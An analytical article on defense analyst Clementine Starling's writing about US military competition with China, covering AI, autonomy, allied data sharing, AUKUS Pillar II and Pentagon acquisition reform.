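# Clementine Starling on AI and Emerging Technology in US Military Competition with China

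## Who Clementine Starling is and what she has written on military technology

Clementine G. Starling, who publishes her more recent work as Clementine Starling-Daniels, analyzes US defense policy. She writes about how the United States should keep a military advantage over China when commercial firms develop much of the relevant technology. For several years she ran Forward Defense, a research program at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Her main subjects are strategy and procurement, and she discusses artificial intelligence alongside drones, hypersonic missiles and satellites.

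Governments have far less control over technology that companies develop and sell around the world. Officials can classify a new sensor invented in a government laboratory and decide who gets it, but a rival's armed forces may be able to buy or copy a commercial chip, small drone or AI model. The advantage then tends to go to whichever military gets the product into regular use first and in quantity. That is why so much of Starling's work concerns how the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025) plans and buys.

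### The 2018 turn from terrorism to China and Russia

Each US administration sets its military priorities in a National Defense Strategy. Defense Secretary James Mattis released the public summary of a new strategy on 19 January 2018. It was the first that Congress had required, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Since the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon had focused much of its attention on terrorist groups and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In those conflicts, US forces could generally go where they wanted and assemble there undisturbed.

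The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) stated that this freedom had ended on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. "Inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism" had become the main concern, and the strategy ranked China and Russia above North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups.

The same officials made the argument about commercial technology that Starling would later take up. They named AI, autonomy, robotics and hypersonics among the technologies that would decide future wars, and warned that competitors would get many of them too, because they would come from the commercial sector. The Pentagon's answer was to invest in military uses of AI and autonomy, "including rapid application of commercial breakthroughs", to strengthen alliances, and to reform a bureaucracy slowed by risk aversion. Starling's later program shares much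 of this outline, but she added detail and objected to how the Pentagon had interpreted its own strategy.

In *How the US can regain the advantage*, Starling-Daniels and Crouch (2021) accepted the 2018 National Defense Strategy's turn toward China and Russia but thought the strategy was too narrow. Crouch was a Marine Corps officer on a fellowship at the Council. They argued that the Pentagon had concentrated on more lethal forces and focused too little on cyberattacks, coercion and other hostile acts short of open war. It had also praised alliances without doing enough to maintain them. Because they expected the defense budget to be flat at best, they wanted the Pentagon to use China's ranking as "prime concern" to decide which new technologies to invest in and which older equipment to give up.

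They based their case for procurement reform on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which ties civilian research and industry to the needs of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They reasoned that if the PLA can draw on commercial technology more easily, the Pentagon has to learn to absorb it faster. This is plausible, but the article is short and they offered no evidence on how quickly either military fields commercial products. They named hypersonic weapons and quantum computing as fields where Chinese progress already posed a risk, but did not mention AI.

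### From the UK Parliament to Beacon Global Strategies

Starling, who is originally from the United Kingdom, came to these subjects through European politics. She studied at the London School of Economics and worked for the campaign to keep Britain in the European Union. She also worked for two members of the UK Parliament on infrastructure, technology policy, supply chains and defense, according to Beacon Global Strategies' *Clementine Starling-Daniels* page.

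Starling first worked on NATO at the Atlantic Council. She supported the alliance's public diplomacy from 2016 and organized task forces on US forces in Europe, military mobility and defense innovation adoption, according to the Atlantic Council's *Clementine G. Starling-Daniels* page. She and Owen Daniels wrote an article on how NATO's command and control could keep working in areas that Russian forces contest. The article appears on the *Clementine G. Starling* page of JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated center for air power.

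*Seizing the Advantage* (2021), by Starling, Wetzel and Trotti, lists Starling as deputy director of the Atlantic Council's Forward Defense program, although Beacon, a Washington advisory firm, describes her as its founding director. She later became director, led about ten staff and forty fellows, and raised money for the program. The Council still listed her as director in May 2025. She then joined Beacon as a vice president in its National Security Technology practice, and she remains a nonresident senior fellow at the Council.

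Beacon Global Strategies' clients are relevant to how to read her advice on procurement. Former officials of the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA founded the firm in 2013. The Intercept (2015), citing Defense News, reported that it soon had more than a dozen clients, primarily defense contractors. Beacon, which says it does not lobby, did not answer The Intercept's requests to name its clients. On its *Practice Areas* page, Beacon offers to help defense and aerospace companies win sales at home and abroad, and to guide technology companies through national security policy. For the practice that Starling joined, it advertises work that will "drive clients toward contract and acquisition wins". When Beacon announced her appointment, a managing director praised her ability to help clients get such wins.

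Companies like these stand to gain if the Pentagon buys faster and from more suppliers, as she has long recommended. That does not make the recommendation wrong, and she made most of it before she took the job. But since the move, she has had a commercial stake in the subject of her procurement advice, and unless Beacon names its clients, outsiders cannot tell how closely a proposal relates to a client's business.

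### What she signed and what she directed

The dates and bylines below follow the Atlantic Council's own listings, apart from the entry for 2022–2024, which covers a commission's whole working life.

- **February 2021:** *How the US can regain the advantage in its next National Defense Strategy*. Co-author, with Crouch.
- **April 2021:** *The Future of Security in Space*, a thirty-year strategy. Co-author.
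- **August 2021:** *A new strategy for US global defense posture*, on where to place US forces. Co-author, with Crouch, Barry Pavel and Christian Trotti.
- **December 2021:** *Seizing the Advantage*, a proposal for the next National Defense Strategy. Lead author, with Tyson Wetzel and Trotti.
- **2022–2024:** Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption. Program director.
- **March 2025:** Final report of the Commission on Software-Defined Warfare. Program director.
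- **April 2025:** Defense News op-ed on the Trump administration's interim defense guidance. Co-author, with Theresa Luetkefend.
- **July 2025:** *A pivot to China—not Asia*, with Edward Brady and Luetkefend, and *Invest in space or lose the high ground*, with Brady. Co-author of both.
- **January 2026:** *Countering Russian escalation in space*. Co-author, with John Klein.

Starling shares the byline on every signed item, so the list doesn't cleanly separate her views from those of her co-authors. Her connection to the two commissions is less direct. Whitney McNamara, Peter Modigliani and Tate Nurkin wrote the software report. A program director can choose a report's subject, raise the money and promote the result, but under the Council's policy on intellectual independence, the authors alone are responsible for its analysis and recommendations. The commissions are good evidence of what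 Starling thought worth promoting in Washington, but weaker evidence of what she would have written herself.

Starling's signed works cover space more than AI. Three are about space, from the strategy the Atlantic Council launched in April 2021 to the report on Russia it published in January 2026. None of her signed works is wholly about AI. AI comes up in them as part of procurement and force design, the choice of what people, units and machines a military should have.

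Other people wrote the Atlantic Council's papers on military AI. In *Eye to eye in AI*, Nurkin and Konaev (2022) blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy, acquisition processes and organizational culture, which is close to Starling's own complaint. James Cartwright and Jags Kandasamy wrote a 2023 memo on AI in joint operations, which appears in the Council's technology listings.

The most ambitious of these papers came earlier. Nurkin and Rodriguez (2019), in *A Candle in the Dark*, proposed a national security strategy for AI under five headings:

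- **Direct:** choose the uses of AI that matter most for security, and share data across government.
- **Engage:** win the cooperation of the high-tech industry.
- **Govern:** lead on standards for ethics and safety.
- **Compete:** contend with China by drawing on allies and recruiting talent.
- **Protect:** guard US technology against theft and unwanted acquisition.

Former Defense Secretary Ashton Carter wrote the foreword. Starling is not among the people the authors thank.

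Nurkin and Rodriguez worried most that the US lead in core AI research would matter less as the methods spread and competition shifted to building and deploying applications. They relied on Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who rated Chinese companies well ahead of American ones in speed, execution and access to data. Lee was by then running a Chinese venture capital firm, so he was hardly a neutral judge. But they also cited a 2017 LinkedIn survey that found 850,000 people in the United States who listed some involvement in AI, compared with 50,000 in China. They treated that count as a rough indication, and warned that alarm about Chinese leadership was nearly as unhelpful as dismissing it.

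The idea that deployment matters more than invention also appears in the work of Starling's innovation commission. But it was already in the 2018 strategy, so the resemblance is not evidence that she took it from this paper.

### Autonomous machines and the way the Pentagon buys them

In writing on military technology, an autonomous system is one that carries out some or all of its tasks without continuous human direction. "Uncrewed" is a looser term, since a person may be steering the machine remotely the whole time. The uncrewed systems in recent wars range from remote-controlled to semi-autonomous and beyond, according to SCSP (2024), a US think tank focused on technological competition. AI matters most in the more autonomous systems. For example, a drone that has to keep navigating after jamming cuts its radio link needs onboard software that can do some of the operator's work.

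An attritable system is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in combat, and it may have no autonomy. The Pentagon combined low cost with autonomy in Replicator, a program that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in 2023. A speaker at Brookings (2025) described the aim as fielding, within two years, numerous autonomous machines that "you could afford to lose". Hicks argued that such systems cost less, put fewer people in danger and take less time to update. Faster updates are of little use if the paperwork for each new version takes years.

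Acquisition is how the Pentagon defines, funds, contracts for and fields equipment and software. The Congressional Research Service divides it into three steps, each with its own rules and officials.

1. **Requirement.** The military establishes what it needs. From 2003 to 2025 it did this mainly through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A military service or agency described a gap in what US forces could do, and if the answer was new equipment, it then specified how that equipment had to perform. A council of senior officers approved the documents.
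2. **Budget.** The Pentagon decides in an annual cycle how much money to request for the program.
3. **Contract.** Officials manage development and purchase through three checkpoints. Milestone A opens work to mature the technology, Milestone B opens engineering development, and Milestone C opens production. Most programs formally begin at Milestone B.

Much of the criticism concerned the first step. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), Alexandra Neenan reported complaints that JCIDS took too long and that its reliance on consensus could delay or kill useful ideas. The process also started from gaps that someone had already reported, which suits replacing an aging aircraft better than adopting an invention the military had not thought to request. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that the Joint Staff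 could not measure how long documents took to get through the process, so it is hard to establish how slow it was.

For a young company, the three steps can create the "valley of death", the gap between a successful prototype and a funded production contract. One office may pay for a prototype and like the result, but a production order needs funding in a later budget and usually an approved requirement. A large contractor can rely on income from other programs while it waits, but a start-up with one product may run out of money first, even if the product works.

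Starling wrote her 2021 papers and the innovation commission did its work under this system, but the Pentagon has since replaced the first step. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS in a memo of 20 August 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). A November follow-up, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), left most requirements to the individual services and required the council of senior officers to rank the military's most pressing operational problems each year. The successor process took effect on 15 January 2026, according to MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a briefing from a military health research symposium.

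The November memo also explicitly addresses the valley of death. Starting with the fiscal 2027 budget cycle, Pentagon budget officials are to set aside part of the money for solutions that have succeeded in experiments, so that a promising system does not have to wait for a service to fit it into its own plans. One service official who had read the August memo agreed that the military could now move much faster, but asked Breaking Defense whether it would be "moving faster in the right direction".

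## 2021: the force she proposed, and the place of AI and allies in it

Starling set out the military she wanted in two publications from 2021, when the Biden administration was preparing its first National Defense Strategy. The February article by Starling-Daniels and Crouch is mostly an outline. They wanted "clear-eyed bets on novel defense innovations", but didn't say which bets to make. They also wrote that if the United States invested now, its "innovative aspects will prevail", a more confident prediction than their evidence supported.

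They wanted allies to act as "security exporters" that take the lead in their own regions, which would free US forces to concentrate on China. They also thought closer cooperation with allies should influence which weapons the Pentagon buys. Starling returned to technology and allies at much greater length in December.

### The argument about data

*Seizing the Advantage*, at nearly seventy pages, is the fullest statement of Starling's views. She wrote it with Wetzel, an Air Force intelligence officer, and Trotti, a colleague at Forward Defense, and five other military officers contributed research and drafting. Her biography in the paper lists deterrence, the placement of US forces, hybrid warfare and transatlantic security among her research interests, but not AI. Wetzel had commanded an intelligence squadron, so he may have strongly influenced the argument about data.

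Starling and her colleagues began by arguing that the Pentagon's technological superiority was eroding, above all in relation to China, and that the time when US forces were ahead in every field was ending. They pointed to China's navy, its stealth fighters and the planned growth of its nuclear arsenal. Those are signs of a stronger military, but they are little evidence of who was ahead in AI, and Starling and her colleagues did not compare the two countries' military use of it.

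They next considered how new weapons would change combat. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, can reach distant targets in minutes. Cyberattacks, lasers and autonomous systems add more ways to disable a target. If targets become easier to destroy, the harder task is to find them, particularly when they move. They therefore concluded that future wars would probably be won by "the side that can best harness available data" and stop the enemy from doing the same.

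One step in this reasoning is doubtful. Starling and her co-authors predicted that collecting data would not be the main problem in future conflicts, because analysts would have more than they could handle. But by their own account, most US surveillance aircraft would not survive a war with China or Russia, and the large satellites then in use could not watch important targets continuously. If the PLA shot down or jammed enough sensors in the first days, US commanders could have too little data. The authors did want more sensors and a network that keeps working when parts of it fail, but that makes their case depend as much on sensors surviving as on software.

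### From sensor to strike

The authors used the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop to explain why speed matters. John Boyd, a retired US Air Force colonel, developed it in briefings he never published, and it later entered official US military doctrine. A commander observes what is happening, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. A side that completes the cycle faster, and accurately, leaves its opponent reacting to events that have already passed.

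The paper singles out mobile missiles as a target that US forces were not good at finding, because they had spent two decades hunting individual people. For example, a truck carrying a ballistic missile can drive out of a tunnel, stop to fire and then leave.

1. **Observe:** a small satellite photographs the truck, and a drone picks up its radio signals.
2. **Orient:** software searches thousands of images for the shape of a launcher and compares the likely matches with the radio signals. An analyst then judges whether the object is a launcher, a decoy or an ordinary truck.
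3. **Decide:** a network sends the location to a commander, who chooses between the aircraft, ships and ground units within range.
4. **Act:** a missile or a group of drones attacks, and the sensors check the result.

AI matters most in the second step, where there is too much material for people to sort in time. It can also help in the fourth, if the truck has moved and the weapon has to find it again.

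Suppose, using invented numbers, that the truck stays in place for thirty minutes. The satellite spots it after five minutes, analysts take fifteen to identify it, the commander takes five to choose a weapon, and the missile flies for ten. The missile lands five minutes after the truck has gone. If software cuts identification to three minutes, the missile lands with seven minutes to spare.

Saving that time doesn't help if the software has picked out a decoy, and it could get civilians killed if the software has picked out a bus. Starling and colleagues expected AI to help intelligence analysts rather than replace them. They did not discuss how often such software makes mistakes, or how an analyst should check its answer in only three minutes.

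### What the Pentagon would buy and give up

AI is a smaller part of the paper's proposed investments than this argument would suggest. The paper groups them under nine headings. The first covers new nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines, and the fourth covers AI in a single paragraph. The authors noted that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had begun to supply useful tools, but that there was "much to do". They wanted AI to help the services repair equipment sooner and deliver supplies faster, and to find patterns in intelligence that analysts might miss.

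They also supported Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services in one data network. In the launcher example, this network carries the truck's location from a satellite to a ship.

The table groups the main non-nuclear proposals by the task they serve.

| Task | Buy | Retire or reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Find targets | Stealthy and attritable surveillance aircraft, small satellites | Either the U-2 or the RQ-4, two aircraft with similar missions; some MQ-9 drones |
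| Make sense of data | AI and software that combines data from many sources | Manual entry and sorting of data |
| Share data | JADC2 networks | Systems that cannot connect to the rest of the force |
| Strike | Drone swarms, uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones, hypersonic missiles, lasers | Marine Corps tanks and towed artillery, which the Marines had begun to give up |

The United States had usually tried to build better weapons than its rivals, at great expense. Starling and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to compete on cost as well, by buying attritable systems, such as cheap drones, in quantity. They recommended a mix that also included expensive uncrewed aircraft able to survive enemy defenses.

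The authors did not price the cuts or the purchases, so it is impossible to say whether one would pay for the other. They expected money to be tight, citing a projection that US defense spending would fall from 3.2 percent of national income in 2019 to 2.8 percent in 2029. They also knew that Congress often protects old equipment, and that it had already stopped the Air Force from retiring one of its two overlapping surveillance fleets.

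The lists are not always consistent. In the general section, the authors gave the MQ-9 as an example of a drone the Pentagon should have fewer of, because it would be unlikely to survive against China. Three pages later, they advised the Marine Corps, which was preparing for operations in the Pacific, to invest in long-endurance drones of the MQ-9 class. They did not explain the difference, though there may be a good reason for it, such as patrols in peacetime or far from Chinese defenses.

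### A modest aim and autonomous weapons

Starling and her colleagues advised the Pentagon not to promise to "win" the competition with China, because they thought nobody could know how long it would last and it could take decades. Although they wrote about dominating future wars, they recommended the fairly modest goal of "relative improvement", meaning a better US security position compared with China and Russia than before.

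This is compatible with wanting to win a war if one breaks out, but it is harder to use as a test of the strategy. The authors called their objectives measurable and wanted regular assessments, but they gave no figures for the US position in 2021 or for the improvement they expected. A Pentagon official could buy everything on the list and still not know whether the US position relative to China's had improved, since China would be buying too.

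They accepted that combat systems could be "fully autonomous" or work in teams with people, and they did not say that a person should have to approve each attack. They also urged the Pentagon to support arms-control talks with China and Russia on several subjects, including the spread of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

These two positions can be compatible. Governments have often built a weapon while negotiating limits on it, and talks about the *spread* of autonomous weapons would not require the United States to give up its own. But the argument about speed makes the positions harder to reconcile. Once software can identify the launcher in three minutes, the commander's five minutes are the obvious next place to save time. Each side then has a reason to hand more of the decision to machines and to distrust an agreement that would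 prevent this.

The authors acknowledged that their strategy could create "undesirable escalatory pressures" and recommended crisis hotlines and rules for close encounters between forces. But the paper gives a much more developed plan for acquiring autonomous weapons than for restraining them. It does not say what Washington should offer on these weapons or how anyone would verify limits on software.

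### Planning with allies from the start

In military terms, a "joint" operation involves several services of one country, while a "combined" operation involves several countries. Starling and colleagues complained that the Pentagon had produced a series of joint concepts, including JADC2, without working out where allies belonged. They proposed the Combined Warfighting Concept instead, which would plan future operations with allies from the beginning, because they thought the United States was very unlikely to fight a major war alone.

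The concept has three parts: sensing, command and control, and "fires", which covers cyberattacks and information operations as well as missiles. These correspond roughly to the stages of Boyd's loop. Starling and her coauthors added the idea that every country in the network should supply data as well as receive it. They also wanted a version that the Pentagon could release to allied governments to help them decide what to buy.

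If a Japanese radar detects a missile launch and the nearest suitable weapon is on an American ship, the data has to reach that ship within minutes, perhaps across a classification boundary. The authors considered US classification policies "outdated" and the existing information-sharing agreements inadequate. They wrote that allied forces still lacked a good common picture of the battlefield after twenty years of work. They called for looser restrictions on sharing with the closest allies, but did not identify the rules to change.

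This part of the paper is persuasive, because a fast network is of limited use if a security officer has to clear each message by hand. But the authors also wanted the Pentagon to build "strategic dependencies" into allies' major weapons and command systems, so that Washington could turn intelligence, advanced encryption and some weapons options on or off. That would give the United States leverage over an ally, but it would also give the ally a good reason to build its own system or keep its most important forces off the shared network. The paper does not address this conflict between the dependencies and the shared network.

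### What AUKUS Pillar II has delivered

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS pact in September 2021, three months before *Seizing the Advantage* came out. Starling and her co-authors cited it as the kind of new partnership they wanted. Its first pillar is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers advanced technologies such as AI, autonomy and quantum systems. Pillar II is a useful test of her case for technology cooperation because the three partners are close allies that already share a great deal of intelligence.

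US arms export rules were an early obstacle because they required licenses for much of the technology that the partners hoped to develop together. In March 2025, Silverberg, Sharpe and Murray wrote in *Making AUKUS work* that these rules were still obstructing joint work, despite reform efforts under three presidents. Forward Defense published their brief while Starling was its director, but she did not co-write it. An exemption for the AUKUS countries had taken effect in September 2024, and the US government finalized it in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*.

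Companies are using the exemption. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, the official who leads Australia's part of Pillar II, said about 620 Australian organizations had registered and had exported more than A$460 million of goods and technology to the other two countries without licenses. But a list of excluded technologies remained a barrier, and Australia was lobbying Congress to change how missile technology is treated. Nockels also described differing cybersecurity standards as one of the more pressing problems for industry. So the 2021 paper's complaint about sharing rules was sound, and five years later the three governments had solved only part of the problem.

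AUKUS innovation has received less money than the political attention to it would suggest. Silverberg and colleagues found that Congress authorized $25 million for it in the 2024 defense policy law, and that the administration requested $79.8 million for Pillar II research and testing in 2025. They judged this far too little and proposed a new Indo-Pacific body with its own capital and purchasing powers.

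Australia has no separate Pillar II budget. *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast*, an article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, criticized this because companies cannot see how much money is available or when to invest. Projects also tend to move through three national systems at different speeds. Nockels defended the arrangement as deliberate, arguing that too many innovation programs have failed in isolation and that a project inside the normal defense budget has an owner who wants the result.

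Both arguments have merit, and they conflict less than they seem to. The Strategist proposed two Pillar II funding lines inside Australia's existing investment program, which would keep the same owner and still let companies see the funding.

The clearest support for Starling's argument came from an exercise in July 2025. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the partners ran AI software on an Australian P-8 patrol aircraft for the first time. It helped the crew process large amounts of data from the three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. This is close to the 2021 paper's description of allied sensors supplying data that AI helps people interpret. In other trials, operators in Australia controlled a large British underwater drone in UK waters, and the partners put jointly developed AI models on robotic systems to show how the systems could disrupt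 a landing from the sea.

These were all tests or demonstrations. Nockels said that much of Pillar II's work is classified, so the public record may understate it. But British MPs complained that the government could not point to any capability in service at scale, according to the UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs*. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026), published in April, concluded that Pillar II had "so far failed to deliver on its promise". The MPs advised against adding more countries for now, according to London Loves Business' *MPs warn Aukus risks collapse amid funding delays and submarine shortages*.

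A month later, defense ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", a set of sensors, weapons and other payloads for underwater drones. According to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), all three countries will be able to use the payloads on their own drones, and delivery will start in 2027. At first, each country will develop payloads for a different purpose and offer them to the other two. Starling and colleagues recommended much the same division of labor in 2021, urging allies to develop complementary equipment instead of all buying or building the same systems.

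In October 2026, Australia showed some of its payloads in public, and the partners tested autonomous and crewed systems together off Southern California, as Singsit (2026) reported in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*. Australia's navy was by then receiving growing numbers of Ghost Shark underwater drones, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026). But Ghost Shark is an Australian program, and Australia is putting A$1.7 billion into the fleet. The partners share only the payloads, which are not due to enter service until 2027.

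Bryce Barros, a fellow at ASPI, argued in ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026) that a successful experiment does not by itself get equipment into use. He said the partners should start with a shared military problem instead of a technology, check whether existing equipment or better cooperation would solve it, and then direct new development at the remaining gaps. He would judge Pillar II by how long it takes to get from an agreed need to first use in the field.

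Starling and her co-authors had also wanted a shared plan for fighting to come first and guide what each country bought. Pillar II began instead with a list of technologies, so its slow start isn't evidence against that part of their argument. The slow start does show that looser rules between close allies are not enough unless someone also places orders.

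## 2022–2024: the argument that the Pentagon adopts technology too slowly

Starling called for faster acquisition in 2021. The next year, Forward Defense launched a Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption to work out how to achieve it, with Starling as program director. Its co-chairs were Mark Esper, a defense secretary in the first Trump administration, and Deborah Lee James, an Air Force secretary under Barack Obama.

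*Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption interim report* (Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani, 2023) set out ten recommendations in April 2023. *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues, 2024) repeated them in January 2024 and added eight case studies. Esper and James wrote the foreword. Starling wrote neither report but is listed in the acknowledgments as one of four people who supervised the work.

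Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, was the main sponsor. Palantir, Primer AI and other companies that sell to the Pentagon also contributed, and several sponsors had an executive on the commission. McNamara and Modigliani were vice presidents at Beacon Global Strategies, the advisory firm Starling later joined. The authors stated that the recommendations were theirs alone, but some sponsors would benefit from easier sales to the Pentagon.

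### Adoption rather than invention

Esper and James argued that the United States had "an innovation adoption problem". They believed the country was good at inventing technology and led in many military technologies, including AI, but that the Pentagon struggled to get them into regular use.

McNamara and colleagues traced the Pentagon's slow adoption of technology to buying rules from a time when it funded more research than anyone else in the world. By 2020, the federal government paid for less than a fifth of US research and development. Even after senior commanders had seen a new system work and asked for it, the Pentagon often took two to four years to approve a requirement, find the money and arrange a contract. They estimated that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon had also fallen by 40 percent in a decade.

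This is good evidence that the process was slow by a start-up's standards, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon was slower than the PLA, because the authors didn't compare the two. They also wrote that only a small percentage of prototypes reached production, but didn't give the figure.

The claim that the United States had no innovation problem rests mainly on the co-chairs' experience in office. A year earlier, Nurkin and Konaev had cited a less favorable assessment from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission considered China an equal of the United States in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications.

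### Obstacles specific to AI

In *Eye to Eye in AI*, which the AI company Accrete funded, Nurkin and Konaev also found the Pentagon's budgeting and contracting poorly suited to software, but several of the obstacles they described had little to do with how the Pentagon buys technology.

- **Testing:** The Pentagon designed its tests for ships, aircraft and tanks, and they end once production begins. Developers keep changing an AI system, so testers have to keep checking it.
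- **Data:** Offices store data separately, which makes it hard to use at scale.
- **Standards:** There was no shared technical standard for trustworthy AI, so a start-up could not easily tell what the Pentagon would expect of it.
- **Trust:** In 2020, an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. The military research program behind the contest still had to work out how to get pilots to rely on such a system.

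Nurkin and Konaev wanted the Pentagon to accept more risk during development. They also warned that it would be counterproductive to try to get ahead of China by fielding AI that was easy to attack or likely to fail. None of the commission's ten recommendations is specifically about testing AI.

### The ten recommendations

1. **Portfolios:** Let five acquisition offices manage related programs as a group.
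2. **Budget lines:** Merge small lines into fewer, broader ones.
3. **Moving money:** Let the Pentagon shift larger sums between lines during the year after notifying Congress.
4. **Defense Innovation Unit (DIU):** Have this office, which works with commercial technology firms, report to the deputy defense secretary.
5. **Private capital:** Open research grants to more investor-backed companies and attract private money to military projects.
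6. **Incentives:** Spend a larger share on production and reduce the cost of complying with Pentagon rules.
7. **Budget documents:** Replace tens of thousands of pages with short summaries and searchable data.
8. **Bridge fund:** Provide $250 million to start buying technologies that succeed in military exercises.
9. **Fast-moving units:** Copy the Space Development Agency, which puts available technology into use quickly.
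10. **Requirements:** Speed up JCIDS, the requirements process, and create a separate route for commercial products.

The recommendations on portfolios, budget lines, moving money, bridge funding and requirements matter most to a company selling AI. In a hypothetical case, a start-up's software for finding missile launchers in satellite images does well in an exercise in April 2023, and the military wants to spend $15 million on it. The Pentagon sent Congress its fiscal 2024 budget request a month earlier, too soon to include the software. The resulting delay is within the range that McNamara and colleagues reported.

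1. **April 2023 to January 2024:** Officers write a requirement and get it through JCIDS. By then, the request for fiscal 2025 is nearly finished.
2. **During 2024:** Planners add the software to the request for fiscal 2026.
3. **Spring 2025:** The request goes to Congress.
4. **1 October 2025:** Fiscal 2026 begins. If Congress has passed the budget, the start-up can get its contract, thirty months after the exercise.

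Congress often misses that date and passes a stopgap law, which largely freezes each budget line at the previous year's amount. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman counted nearly five years of such stopgaps between 2011 and 2023. Hicks was deputy defense secretary under Joe Biden, and Sherman was her speechwriter.

Each reform would remove a different part of the delay.

| Reform | What changes for the start-up | Earliest money |
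|---|---|---|
| Faster requirements | Officials confirm the need by June 2023, in time for the fiscal 2025 request | October 2024 |
| Portfolios | An office already has a broad requirement for image-analysis software, so nobody has to write a new one | Depends on the budget |
| Broader budget lines | The office uses money that a delayed project in the same line cannot spend yet | Summer 2023, if the need is already approved |
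| Freer movement of funds | The office takes money from another line, and Congress has thirty days to object | Summer 2023, with the same condition |
| Bridge fund | The software wins one of at most five awards, within 180 days of the exercise | October 2023 |

The bridge fund helps most directly, but five awards would leave out most start-ups. The commission also wanted to let the Pentagon move funds more freely. At the time, the Pentagon needed approval from Congress to move more than $10 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was less. The commission wanted to require only notification, except for large projects that Congress had never funded. The start-up's software could well be one of those, unless the office bought it as an upgrade to an existing program.

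Broader budget lines would also give Congress less control. The Pentagon had more than 1,700 lines for research and procurement, nearly 700 of them under $20 million, and the commission wanted to cut at least 200 a year for three years. In July 2023, Senate appropriators rejected a related idea, blanket permission to start projects outside the normal budget review, arguing that it would weaken Congress's constitutional power over spending. They also pointed out that the committees approved most mid-year requests and that the Pentagon had not fully used the flexibility it already had. The commission's report does not really answer this reasonable objection.

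### A success that took six years

One of the eight case studies follows software for US Northern Command, which defends the US homeland. Its commander worried that his staff could not combine intelligence quickly enough to spot threats. In 2017, the command asked DIU to find a supplier. DIU asked companies to demonstrate their software on live tracking data instead of writing long proposals.

The winning company, which the report does not name, improved its product with each release using feedback from the command's staff. The Air Force later brought the software into a larger command-and-control program. In July 2023, the company won a three-year contract worth $61 million. The product now also includes AI-generated recommendations.

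McNamara and colleagues presented this as a success, and staff did get useful software along the way. But the contract came six years after the first request, and the company kept going by investing its own money and accepting slower growth. A start-up under pressure from its investors might have given up.

### What Congress and the Pentagon enacted

McNamara and colleagues reported that by November 2023, Congress or the Pentagon had carried out six of the commission's ten recommendations at least in part. That count was generous, because much of their evidence was language in House or Senate bills that had not yet become law. The clearest evidence of direct influence is that the Navy cited the commission when it chose an office to test portfolio management in September 2023. DIU also began reporting directly to the defense secretary, but that happened around the time of the interim report,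 so the commission probably wasn't the cause.

Bigger changes came under the second Trump administration. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Steckler 2026), describes how the Pentagon replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible for a group of related systems. This goes well beyond the five trial portfolios the commission wanted. The Pentagon also abolished JCIDS, which the commission had only asked it to modernize. Congress included parts of two procurement reform bills in its defense policy act for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon plans to start reserving money in fiscal 2027 for successful experiments, an arrangement that closely resembles the bridge fund.

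The commission therefore anticipated much of what followed, though many others had recommended similar changes. According to Hicks and Sherman, one earlier panel had made 93 recommendations by 2019.

Steckler saw drawbacks in the new system. JCIDS was slow, but it had helped define what the military needed, and without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build. Putting a single office in charge also doesn't guarantee that a program will run on time. The F-35 fighter has had one since 2001 and still ran more than a decade late. The Pentagon also lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* reports that more than 3,000 contracting officers and related staff left in eighteen months, and that officials still specify products in too much detail. Scale AI sells to the military, so it has an interest in looser specifications, but the loss of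 staff is a problem for any reform that relies on officials' judgment.

### Replicator as a test

Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023 and gave the Pentagon 18 to 24 months to field several thousand attritable autonomous systems for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere. McNamara and colleagues listed the program as a sign of progress.

By August 2025, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most were Switchblade attack drones, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The comparison is a little harsh, since a war in the Pacific would require longer-range drones. But at the Switchblade's price, the Pentagon could not easily buy the quantities it had promised.

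Hicks and Sherman defended their design of the program. They did not ask for a separate budget line because Senate appropriators wanted new projects to use existing money and leave the military services in charge. They expected to need about $500 million in each of two years. To save time, officials from different offices confirmed a requirement together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office as usual. Hicks approved the first systems before Christmas 2023, less than four months after the announcement. Identifying needs and choosing systems can normally take one to two years.

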